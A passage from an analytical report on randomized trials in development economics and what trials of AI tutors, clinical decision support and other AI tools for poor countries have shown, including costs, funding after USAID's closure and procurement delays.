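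When Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer won the Nobel Prize in 2019, J-PAL estimated that programmes its researchers had evaluated reached more than 400 million people after expanding. It now estimates 850 million. These figures count everyone a programme reached, whether or not it helped them much. Ogden quotes critics who found that fewer than 5% of J-PAL's evaluations had led to large-scale programmes. Both claims can be true because a single programme can reach millions of people. Research on Indonesia's rice subsidy, for example, contributed to a system of identity cards that reached 65.67 million people.

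### The conditions behind it, and whether AI projects share them

The early programmes were cheap. In another Indian trial, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues offered parents a kilogram of lentils, worth about a dollar, each time they brought a child for immunization. In communities with vaccination camps and lentils, 39% of young children were fully immunized, compared with 18% with camps alone and 6% with neither. When adding a family costs a few dollars, a charity can afford a trial large enough to get a clear answer.

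Many AI tools share this advantage, since serving one more pupil costs little once the tool exists. But testing a cheaper tool doesn't cost less, and CGD notes that donors commonly cap evaluation at some share of a project's budget. Under a 10% cap, a $1 million programme can spend $100,000 on evaluation, while a $200,000 AI version can spend only $20,000 to test the same number of children.

The Kenyan and Indian trials also had outcomes that were easy to agree on and quick to measure, such as attendance, test scores and vaccinations. So do AI tools that teach algebra or help a nurse decide which patients need a hospital. A general assistant is harder to evaluate this way because teachers might use it to write letters, plan lessons or look up the law, and researchers would have to choose one of these to measure before they knew which mattered most.

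Partners who agree to randomize are harder to find for AI trials. ICS had little to lose from a lottery. Santiago Levy, who ran a large cash-transfer programme in Mexico, expected the government to lose the next election and thought a trial might stop its successor from cancelling the programme. Software has no natural shortage that would call for a lottery, because a company can offer its tutor to every school at once. If it holds the tutor back from half of them, it may lose sales, and pupils in those schools can often use a chatbot at home anyway. Governments, which can expand a programme most easily, have also been somewhat less involved in AI trials. CGD found that 14.1% of all trials in the American Economic Association's registry involved a government, compared with 10.7% of AI-related trials.

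Trials benefited both partners, since the charity got an answer and the economist got a paper. Ogden thinks trials spread partly because young economists needed to produce credible, new and publishable work, and trials let them do so. The same incentive applies to AI projects run by economists. CGD says AI-related studies are on track to make up one in five registered trials, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. That share may be too high, because CGD searched for terms such as "machine learning", which could appear in the plan for a trial of something else. Computer scientists get much less credit than economists for the same work, and even economists get little for testing an existing tool in a new country, which is often what a ministry needs.

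AI projects most clearly lack donors who will pay to expand whatever passes a trial. GiveWell's recommendations bring such donors to bed nets and a few other health programmes, none of which is an AI tool, and the new AI funds pay mainly for trials. Donors can also act more easily when trial results stay valid. A bed net bought today works much like the ones in an old trial, while an AI tool may have changed several times since it was tested.

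Kremer himself puts less weight on money. In his prize lecture, *Experimentation, Innovation, and Economics*, Kremer (2019) credits the method's success to close work with practitioners, attention to specific practical questions and the chance to try again quickly. AI developers could copy all three, though how quickly they can try again depends on how long each trial takes.

### Whether results hold elsewhere

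External validity is the degree to which a result found in one place, time or product version holds in another. Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel Prize in economics, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright have made it central to their criticism of trials. A trial measures what one organization achieved with its own staff, in one culture, during one period, and the same programme might do nothing somewhere else. They also argue that a randomized study is not automatically better than one that uses another method.

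Deaton (2019) returned to the criticism in *Randomization in the tropics revisited*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book about the controversy. Ogden, who also contributed, says none of the leading economists who run trials agreed to take part. In *The Experimental Approach to Economics*, Banerjee and Duflo accept that the concerns about experiments are real but say many also apply to other research. For example, an ordinary survey from one Kenyan district also describes only that district.

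The history of the Indian remedial lessons supports both sides. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues repeated the trial in a harder rural setting with Pratham, the charity that developed the approach, and the results were positive again. But when government schools took over the lessons between 2008 and 2010, the results were largely disappointing. Government teachers were able to give the lessons, but most chose not to. The researchers then redesigned the programme so that teachers would see the lessons as a core part of their job, and in 2012–13 it worked. By 2019 the teacher-led version had reached almost five million children in more than 100,000 schools.

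A critic can fairly say that the original result alone would have misled a government that copied it. But it took more trials to discover the problem and show that the new version had solved it. This took five trials over more than a decade, with a charity involved throughout, which is a long time for a funder to keep paying.

Economists have directly tested how well results from one place apply in others. One group ran trials of a programme for extremely poor households in six countries at about the same time. In five of them, the programme raised consumption, its main aim, and its estimated benefits exceeded its cost. Rachael Meager reanalysed several trials of microcredit (small loans to poor people) and found that results differed less between places than they had seemed to. Hunt Allcott studied an energy-saving campaign and found that a trial in one city predicted the effect in another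 rather badly, but better than other common methods did.

Researchers who try several analyses may publish only the one that passes the usual statistical threshold, which makes weak effects look solid. Eva Vivalt found that this happens less in randomized trials than in studies using other methods, and that trials have improved over time. Her evidence mainly concerns whether a result is right where researchers found it, which has to be established before it makes sense to ask whether the result holds elsewhere.

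### The problems that trials leave out

Lant Pritchett, a development economist and persistent critic of randomized trials, argues that they are used to pursue gains that are too small. Suppose average income in a poor country is $1,000 a year. After twenty years it will be about $1,490 if the economy grows at 2% a year, and about $3,210 if it grows at 6%. An excellent programme that raises the incomes of a fifth of the population by 10% would add about $30 to the lower average, while the faster growth would add about $1,720, nearly sixty times as much.

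However, a funder can pay for the programme directly but can't buy growth. If research on growth cost the same as the programme, it would be the better investment in this example only if it raised the country's chance of taking the faster path by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Ogden is sceptical that it could. He points out that tens of thousands of economists had supported free trade for decades, yet in 2019 governments seemed ready to abandon it.

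Pritchett also doubts that governments act on trials, since politics, budgets and habit decide most policy. Even one of J-PAL's own successes offers some evidence for this. Researchers in the Indian state of Karnataka tested fingerprint scanners that recorded health workers' attendance. Attendance improved among other medical staff but not among doctors, and babies' birth weights rose substantially. The government ended the scheme, which J-PAL counts as a decision that saved millions of dollars. That may have been the right choice, but the higher birth weights are evidence against it.

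The argument resumed in 2026, when Todd Moss, who works on electricity in poor countries, wrote in *More evidence won't save development* that trials have pushed economists towards whatever is easy to randomize. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. His example is a trial in western Kenya that connected very poor households to the electricity grid and found little benefit after two or three years. Moss expects electricity to matter most in workshops and factories, but no business would agree to blackouts for a trial.

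Karlan replied in *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor*. He says governments can't electrify every town at once, so they could choose the order by lottery and compare towns that get power early with towns that get it late. He adds that Moss's preferred policy might fail for unforeseen reasons. Businesses may lack the money for machines, or the roads to reach customers. Macroeconomists, who study whole economies, can explain afterwards why South Korea grew rich and Bolivia didn't, but they couldn't have predicted it.

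Karlan also disputes that trials dominate the field, and Jessica Leight's research supports him. She classified 1,600 development papers published in leading journals between 2021 and 2025 and found that 25% were trials. *What does the development economics literature study the most?* reports that the most common topic was firms, ahead of health and education. But trials' share of research money could be very different from their share of papers. If a trial costs $300,000 and every other paper costs $50,000, a quarter of the papers would take two thirds of the money.

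3ie's *The wrong fight* agrees with Moss that academic careers reward questions that suit the method, and with Karlan that this is no reason to give up trials. For reforms that can't be randomized, it recommends methods such as process tracing, in which researchers set out how a policy should have produced a result and look for evidence at each step. These methods are better than nothing, but they give weaker evidence than trials of what would have happened without the policy. 3ie develops and promotes them, so it isn't a neutral judge.

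It also tried to trace why decision-makers used evidence in 81 research projects. The best predictors were whether researchers had involved decision-makers early enough, whether someone inside the agency supported the work, and whether the agency had a formal way of using evidence. The study had to be sound, but further improvements in its methods mattered much less. Pritchett commented under the article that it was too polite to the people who run trials. He thinks the evidence movement itself spread without good evidence that it worked, because it was politically and organizationally useful.

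Few economists on either side claim that trials can answer everything. In *The Influence of Randomized Controlled Trials on Development Economics Research*, Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer (2016) say that many development questions, though by no means all, are about cause and effect. When funders require a trial, they risk steering researchers toward problems that suit one. A similar incentive affected teachers in one of the first Kenyan trials. Those who could earn bonuses for exam results spent more time preparing pupils for those exams, and scores on other exams didn't change.

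Funding AI on the basis of randomized evaluations would favour tools that individuals use and that produce results within a year or two, such as an AI tutor. A system that helps a health ministry decide where to build hospitals affects the whole country at once, so there may be no comparison group, and the benefits could take a decade to appear. A fund that supports only applied AI with measured impact would probably choose the tutor even if the hospital system were worth more.

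Dropping the requirement would also be risky, because nobody can check a claim that an untested system is worth a billion dollars, and its developers have good reason to make one. The textbook trial shows the danger, since even Kremer had expected textbooks to work. A sensible funder might require a trial wherever one is feasible and set aside a fixed share of its budget for important projects where it isn't.

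### What the closure of USAID did

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was one of the largest aid donors in the world, with $35.49 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. In *Potential Implications of the Suspension of USAID on Funding for Development Research*, Garvey describes how it both paid for aid programmes and supported research into whether they worked. Karlan, its former chief economist, says he helped shift $1.7 billion of its spending towards more cost-effective programmes.

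The Trump administration cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes in early 2025 (The National, 2025). On 26 February alone it ended thousands of contracts, including some with J-PAL's researchers, regional offices and partners, according to J-PAL's *Reflecting on the end of USAID*. Over the previous two decades, USAID had helped pay for many studies by J-PAL's researchers, including trials of cash transfers in Liberia and Malawi and of secondary school scholarships in Ghana. Its Development Innovation Ventures fund had also helped take the Indian remedial lessons to Zambia.

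Causal Design, a small firm that evaluates aid programmes, lost 80% of its work and had no employees by June 2025. The administration also cancelled a USAID grant to an organization in Uganda for a study of a new way to provide health services to neglected communities, according to Devex, a news site about aid.

There seems to be no published total for the trial funding that was lost. The damage also goes beyond the research budget, because a trial needs a programme to test. If an aid agency stops paying for a clinic, researchers can't compare villages with and without one, even if a foundation would still pay for the survey.

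The effects are only starting to show in published research. Cilliers (2026) reviewed about 200 papers from a conference on African economies at Oxford and found that the share based on trials had been steady at 28–30% since 2021. He thinks this share may fall because funding cuts mean fewer new trials, and he expects more economists to use tax records, satellite images and other existing data.

Trial registrations haven't fallen overall. CGD counted 1,650 in 2024, about as many in 2025, and around 900 in the first half of 2026. If that pace continues and a fifth of the 2026 trials involve AI, about 1,440 won't. That would be fewer non-AI trials than in 2024, unless more than about 210 of that year's trials involved AI. The totals also include rich countries, where researchers run a large share of trials and USAID paid for very little. Trials in the poorest countries could therefore have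 dropped sharply without changing the total much.

Moss and Karlan agree that better evidence would not have saved the agency. Karlan knows of no analysis of the agency's effectiveness that informed the decision to close it, and 3ie says the people who made that decision weren't interested in what studies had found. Trials had helped donors choose programmes, but they gave American politicians little reason to keep paying for aid.

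## What AI projects for social problems have achieved in trials

Economists have planned far more trials of AI than they have finished. CGD counted 10,214 trials entered in two economics registries between 2019 and mid-2026, of which 739, about 7%, involved AI. AI's share of new entries has grown quickly, so most of the 739 must be recent, and many won't have published results for another year or more.

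Researchers register somewhat more trials in rich countries than in poorer ones, although rich countries have only 17% of the world's people. AI makes up a smaller share of trials in poorer countries, but that share is rising just as fast. The comparison is rough because CGD could identify the country for only about two thirds of the AI trials. The count also misses many medical trials, which researchers usually register elsewhere.

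J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook*, a guide for governments and donors published in February 2026, describes how AI can be used in social programmes to find people who need help, give them personal and timely support, help frontline workers such as nurses, make organizations more efficient, reduce bias, and raise public revenue. J-PAL concedes that completed studies of these six uses are still scarce. It also warns that the data AI tools continually produce on how often people use them can't show whether anyone is better off.

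### Four levels of testing

The Agency Fund, a charitable funder, worked with J-PAL and CGD on a framework that separates four levels of testing, which Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, describe. For an algebra tutor, they would be:

| Level | What the developer checks |
|---|---|
| Model output | Whether the explanations of algebra are correct |
| Product | Whether pupils can use the tutor easily and come back to it |
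| User behaviour | Whether pupils practise more, or try harder problems |
| Final outcome | Whether pupils do better in an exam they sit without the tutor |

More accurate predictions often don't lead to better social outcomes. According to J-PAL's *AI for social good*, a machine learning tool in India identified tax fraud more accurately than existing methods, but the government collected no more tax. This was partly because the tax authority's procedures made it hard to act on the tool's findings.

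Users can also like a product that does little for them. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI tools that advise farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a study of 800 farmers, the tools had an excellent "net promoter score" of about 60, meaning that keen users outnumbered critics by 60 percentage points. But farmers may rate the tools highly because they enjoy talking to an adviser in their own language, even if they harvest no more maize.

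Changes in behaviour can mislead too. In one trial, 69 children new to programming learned to write code, some with an AI helper. Those with the helper did 1.67 SD better during the training, a very large effect, but no better than the others on a test without it.

A tool that works for its users may still have little effect on average if few people use it. Developers of educational technology often see voluntary take-up of around 5%. If a tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations among the pupils who use it properly, and 5% of pupils do so, the average gain is 0.015 standard deviations.

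Fuletra and You interviewed organizations that build AI tools for social purposes and found that most rely on early signs of impact. Intelehealth, which provides telemedicine, tracks the length of consultations and the accuracy of diagnoses. Adalat AI, which makes software for courts, treats higher productivity as a stand-in for better justice. These organizations are mostly small, their products keep changing, and better health or justice can take years to appear. Early signs are a sensible way to decide what to fix next, but a government deciding whether to buy a tool for a whole country needs to know whether it improves health or justice.

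### Education

Education has the most trials that measure final outcomes. As a benchmark for AI projects, the median education programme that researchers have tested in poorer countries raised test scores by about 0.10 standard deviations.

| Place and tool | Pupils | Compared with | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Gemini in maths lessons | 1,763 | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 SD |
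| Nigeria, Copilot in after-school English | 759 tested | No after-school sessions | +0.24 SD |
| Ghana, maths tutor on WhatsApp | About 500 | The same classes without the tutor | +0.36 SD |
| Brazil, feedback on essays | About 19,000 | Schools without the tool | +0.09 SD |
| Turkey, ordinary GPT-4 in maths practice | 839 in the whole trial | Practice without AI | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey, GPT-4 that gave hints | 839 in the whole trial | Practice without AI | −0.01 SD |

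The most prominent trial of 2026 took place in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Google's LearnLM Team and the organization Fab AI, who describe it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), randomly chose which maths classes in each year group would use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks pupils questions instead of giving answers. Twenty-four classes used it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, and another 24 had ordinary lessons. In the Guided Learning lessons, pupils shared a device in pairs, and the teacher set the task and led a discussion afterwards.

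The gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

But the researchers randomized only 48 classes, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. If the tool did nothing, a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That meets the usual statistical threshold, but not the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends for new claims about AI. The trial's entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry gives a main sample of 1,423 pupils, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. The comparison classes also had no devices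 for these lessons, so the tablets, the pair work and the novelty may account for some of the gain.

Stronger pupils gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started 1 SD above average, and about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. The LearnLM Team says this pattern is common in educational technology and expects that a more capable model alone won't fix it. The team suspects that motivation and weak reading hold some pupils back.

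The Turkish trial shows how much the design of a tool can matter. High school students who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but did worse than them in a later exam taken without it. A second group used a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and did about as well in the exam as the students without AI.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compares this trial with 13 others in which students used AI and later took a test without it. Every effect of 0.40 SD or more comes from a study with fewer than 200 students. Of the seven larger studies, three found a clear gain from at least one version of the tool, and four found no gain or a loss. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be less likely to publish a small study that found no effect,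 so an average of all 14 would probably overstate the benefit.

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay, and allowed about half of them to use AI. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the second result is only weakly significant. Students who mainly had the AI explain things kept more of the gain than the few who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect the kind of student who asks for an explanation. Middlebury students are also strong readers with an average SAT score near 1,400, so it is hard to predict from their results how AI would affect a fourteen-year-old who struggles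 with fractions.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. First-year senior secondary students in nine schools volunteered, and places were assigned by lottery. After six weeks, students who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations (SD) higher in English than those who did not. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's regular end-of-term exam, which covered more than the sessions had taught. The often-quoted gain of 0.31 SD comes from a combined test that included questions about AI.

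The losers got no extra lessons, so the gain reflects both Copilot and six more weeks of supervised English practice. Many students also missed the final test: 36% of the winners and 50% of the losers. The trial understates the gain if the losers who stayed away were mostly weak students, and overstates it if they were mostly strong ones. De Simone and colleagues calculate that a full school year of sessions could raise scores by more than 2 SD, but that assumes every extra day would help as much as the days in a six-week programme, which seems unlikely.

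*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp, with students in Ghana. Two groups had the same classes and hours, but one could use a phone to practise with Rori for an hour a week in study hall. The study found a gain of 0.36 SD for the Rori group after a year. The researchers call the study preliminary, and one of them works for Rising Academies, the school group behind Rori.

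The Brazilian essay trial is by far the largest and found the smallest gain. *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, by Ferman, Lima and Riva, tested two versions of Letrus in the state of Espírito Santo. One gave students instant automated scores and comments, and the other added paid human graders. The trial covered 178 public schools, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*.

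Vota (2026), in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*, reports that both versions of the Letrus software raised scores on the national exam essay by 0.094 SD, so adding human graders made no difference. The gain is nearly twice the median effect of about 0.05 SD for programmes aimed at students in their last year of school. The state distributed 8,000 notebook computers across all the schools, including those without Letrus, so the trial measured the effect of the software, not the hardware. But officials had picked schools that were ready to use online technology, and only one was rural. The trial took place in 2019, before ChatGPT. If researchers repeated it now, many students in the comparison schools could get comments on their essays from a free chatbot, and the measured gain might shrink even if Letrus had improved.

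Other tools help the teacher. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (*Complementing Teachers*, 2026) are testing ShaIA in Bogotá. The tool helps maths teachers plan lessons for classes with a wide range of ability. Halfway through the trial, pupils in schools with the tool answered 34.8% of questions correctly, compared with 31.6% in the other schools, according to IPA's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*. The gain is about 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, depending on the method. The final results could look quite different, because the halfway test covered only 29 of 158 schools, which the researchers didn't choose at random, and a few schools in the trial had switched groups.

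Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to human tutors what to say next, in a US trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 a year per tutor. The researchers measured mastery with a short quiz at the end of a session. Scores on such a quiz are easier to raise than scores on an exam months later.

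*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi in five British schools. The AI drafted messages to pupils, and an expert tutor revised each one until it was good enough to send. These pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. Human tutors are much harder to outperform than ordinary lessons. But the trial had only 165 pupils, and because a person checked every message, the results don't show how the AI would do unsupervised.

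### Health

The best evidence on how an AI tool affects patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Penda built AI Consult into its electronic records, where a language model reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes.

An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared 39,849 primary care visits with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits that used the tool. OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, took part in the study.

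In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients got better. They randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool, left 51 without it, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, and an expert panel judged it from what happened to each patient.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
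|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the patients seen with and without the tool were spread differently across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with AI Consult, while at the Pipeline clinic only 90 of 675 did. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

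Their other measurements suggest that the benefit faded because the officers often did not fully follow the tool's advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought most of their decisions unjustified.

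Officers with the tool also wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the tool made no clear difference to how often officers used antibiotics correctly or started treating high blood pressure. Reviewers who judge care from written notes can't always tell whether the treatment was better or just better described, which is a reason to be careful with the earlier study's error rates too.

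AI Consult may still help patients. Fewer than 200 treatments failed in the trial, so it could detect only a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions. Penda also checks its staff's work more closely than many clinics do, which leaves less for the tool to correct.

The trial's two-week follow-up was also short. Njeri, a Nairobi clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed fine 14 days later, and the trial would have recorded no failure.

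Colleagues in the same clinic may also have shared what they learned from the tool, which would make the two groups more alike. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a medical chatbot for patients, can detect this kind of spillover. It randomized 179 doctors, and then the patients of about two thirds of them, across some 17,700 visits. Among patients without the chatbot, researchers can therefore compare those whose doctor also saw chatbot users with those whose doctor saw none.

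A simpler tool may be easier to evaluate because it has a narrower aim. In Kenya, pregnant women who received messages and access to an AI-powered helpdesk knew more, prepared better for birth and took better care of themselves and their newborns, according to J-PAL. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, Esther Duflo and colleagues are testing a handheld heart monitor that health workers take from house to house, along with a model that estimates the risk of a silent heart attack. The researchers will measure whether more people are diagnosed and then follow up, according to J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good*.

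### Business advice, courts and public offices

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no clear effect on average, but businesses that were already doing well gained roughly 15%, while struggling ones did about 8% worse.

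If the two groups are the same size, those figures average to a gain of 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero among 640 businesses whose income varies from month to month. A government that looked only at this average might cancel the adviser and lose the gains, while a company might expand it after looking only at its most successful users, and so harm the poorest ones. Otis and colleagues found that struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. The result is better treated as a warning than as a rule, because researchers who divide people into groups can usually find one that did better than another.

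Stronger students also gained more in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, whereas Tutor CoPilot helped the pupils of weaker tutors the most. This may be because people need some skill to judge an AI's advice, and even the weaker trained tutors have enough. Four trials are too few to be confident in this explanation.

In other public services, the effect has often depended on who received the AI's output. A Mexican programme gave people in labour disputes a prediction of how their court case would end and told them about conciliation services. More of them settled immediately, but only when the worker received the information in person. In Chile, AI-assisted monthly reports made government purchasing officers more efficient only when their managers could also see them.

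American universities have tried a chatbot that reminds admitted students what they must do before term starts. It increased on-time enrolment at one university, but in a second setting it helped only some students. J-PAL, which reports these results, concludes that a programme needs another evaluation when it moves to a new setting.

### Targeting and forecasting

Older projects used AI to decide who should get help. In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people during the pandemic but had no full register of who was poor. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, trained a model on satellite images and mobile phone records to find them. The model wrongly left out 4–21% fewer eligible people than the government's alternative of choosing whole areas, but 9–35% more than a complete national register would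 have.

This is a test of the model's output. Families benefited from the cash, and the model helped send it to more of the right families quickly in a crisis. The model would help much less in a country with a good register.

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Its staff can phone only some of the women to encourage them to continue. In a 2022 study of about 23,000 women, Aditya Mate and colleagues used a model to choose whom to phone. These calls reduced the decline in listening by about 30% compared with making no such calls. The study did not measure the effect on the health of the mothers and babies.

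Research on forecasts has come closer to measuring final outcomes. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Fiona Burlig and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial across 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, where some farmers received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers planted less land when the forecast was for later rain than they had expected, and spent more on seed and other inputs when it was for earlier rain. The trial is evidence that farmers act on a good forecast, though this one did not depend on recent AI weather models. AI can make forecasts more accurate or cheaper, and in 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

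Lorvo (2026) points out in *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* that an accurate flood forecast has limited value if households don't receive it in time or can't act on it. Researchers are working with Google in India to compare ways of delivering flood warnings.

### Projects without a result

Trials make AI projects as a whole look better than they are, because a developer with a failing product has little reason to invite an economist to test it. Nobody keeps a systematic list of pilots that stop early. CGD wants a public register of these pilots, with prizes for teams that report ones they abandoned.

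In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to be a personal assistant for every student. The company that built it collapsed within a few months, and the district switched the chatbot off. By then the district had paid about $3 million and had no measurement of whether students had learned anything.

Before the Penda trial's results came out, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers behind it, said that most tools that help with diagnosis get stuck in pilots and never prove their value, according to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*. Earlier health projects on mobile phones had the same trouble. By 2012, Uganda had so many overlapping pilots that its government temporarily banned new ones.

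According to IPA's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach*, Peru spent $180 million on a programme to give laptops to schoolchildren, and IPA's evaluation in 318 primary schools found no effect on learning or a negative one. IPA also tested computer training for more than 1,100 young Kenyans, who were no more likely to find work afterwards.

Vota worries that donors are about to repeat this with AI. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged about $400 million for AI in schools, and Vota argues that no trial comparable to the Brazilian one supports the tools the foundation cites as proof in its annual report. The foundation's chief executive has said its education work is still fairly small. Vota's criticism is fair if most of the money buys tools, but much weaker if a good part pays for trials. The foundation has paid for a demanding test before, since it funded the Penda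 trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Dean Karlan told Devex at the India summit that there was more excitement about AI tools than evidence on whether they have an impact (Davison, 2026, *AI tools that actually do something*). More evidence is coming from the first round of J-PAL's Project AI Evidence, which has four full trials and four pilots. Besides the heart monitors, they cover a matching tool for job seekers in France and an app in Uganda that gives coffee farmers advice based on photographs of their beans.

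### Cost compared with older programmes

Few of these trials have published full costs, which makes them hard to compare with programmes that don't use AI. CGD praises the speed of the Sierra Leone trial but says it is unclear whether the programme was cheap to run. The available figures still show how cheap an AI tool would have to be to compete with programmes that don't use one.

The remedial lessons that Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested in Indian cities are a demanding benchmark. In their second year, the lessons raised average scores by 0.28 SD and cost about $2.25 per child. That is roughly $4 in today's money, or about $1.43 per 0.1 SD.

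| Programme | Gain | Highest cost per pupil that would match the Indian lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Gemini | 0.26 SD | $3.70 |
| Nigeria, Copilot | 0.24 SD | $3.40 |
| Ghana, Rori | 0.36 SD | $5.10 |
| Brazil, Letrus | 0.09 SD | $1.30 |

A $150 tablet that lasts three years costs $50 a year. In Sierra Leone, each class used the devices for two periods a week, and pupils shared them in pairs. A school that used every tablet for 20 periods a week could serve ten pairs with each one, at $2.50 per pupil a year. That would leave $1.20 of the $3.70 limit for electricity, internet access, training and the AI itself. A school that used the tablets with only one class would pay $25 per pupil, nearly seven times the limit. A programme like this can match the Indian lessons only if schools already have the devices or share them among many classes.

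The comparison is rough. Wages differ between countries, and a standard deviation on one test isn't the same as on another. A year after the lessons ended, the Indian gains had shrunk to about 0.1 SD. The Sierra Leone and Nigerian tests came straight after the programmes, and those gains may fade too. Many rich countries would also welcome a gain of 0.26 SD for $25, since they pay far more for tutoring.

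The only cost available from the Penda trial is for the language model, at about four cents per patient. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's central estimate, the model costs $8 for each failure prevented. Officers with the tool also prescribed about 15 cents less in antibiotics per patient, which is more than the model cost. But the four cents excludes the engineers, training and electronic records that the tool needs to work.

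Bed nets are a tougher comparison, since GiveWell has estimated that they save a life for about $5,000. At four cents per patient, $5,000 would pay for AI Consult in 125,000 visits. Six patients died during the trial, and at that rate about 77 of the 125,000 would die. The tool would match bed nets by preventing one of those deaths, an effect far too small for the trial to detect. If the full cost were a dollar per patient, $5,000 would pay for only 5,000 visits. About three of those patients would die, and the tool would have to prevent one of the three deaths.

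## Why measured AI projects struggle to raise money

Google, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation backed several of the AI trials that have reported results. Most developers of AI tools for social problems have no such backer. They have to find funders to pay for building the tool, testing whether it works, and bringing it to more people. The potential funders of each step have reasons to hold back, some of them good.

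### Customers who can't pay, and governments that buy slowly

Sales usually show a company whether its product is worth making, but not when the users have no money. A maize farmer in Kenya may value good advice highly but be unable to pay for it, and a fourteen-year-old has no money for algebra lessons. The developer has to sell to a government or a charity instead, which may take years to decide.

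Buying AI tools can be slow even when the money is available. In July 2023 England's National Health Service launched a £21 million programme to put AI tools for chest diagnosis into 66 hospital trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the 12 regional networks that bought the tools. Contracts were expected by November 2023, but the three networks they followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, the tools were working in 43 of the 66 trusts.

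Each network had to assess between four and nine bids, and some panel members doubted that they could tell a good AI tool from a bad one. Losing bidders asked for explanations, and some brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their hospitals, so in some networks every trust had to complete its own. None of these problems seems to have come from unusual incompetence. Of the 16 companies that bid, only two won contracts in the networks studied. A large company can absorb a failed bid or a ten-month delay, but either might put a small company with a year's cash out of business.

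### Evidence that others can use for free

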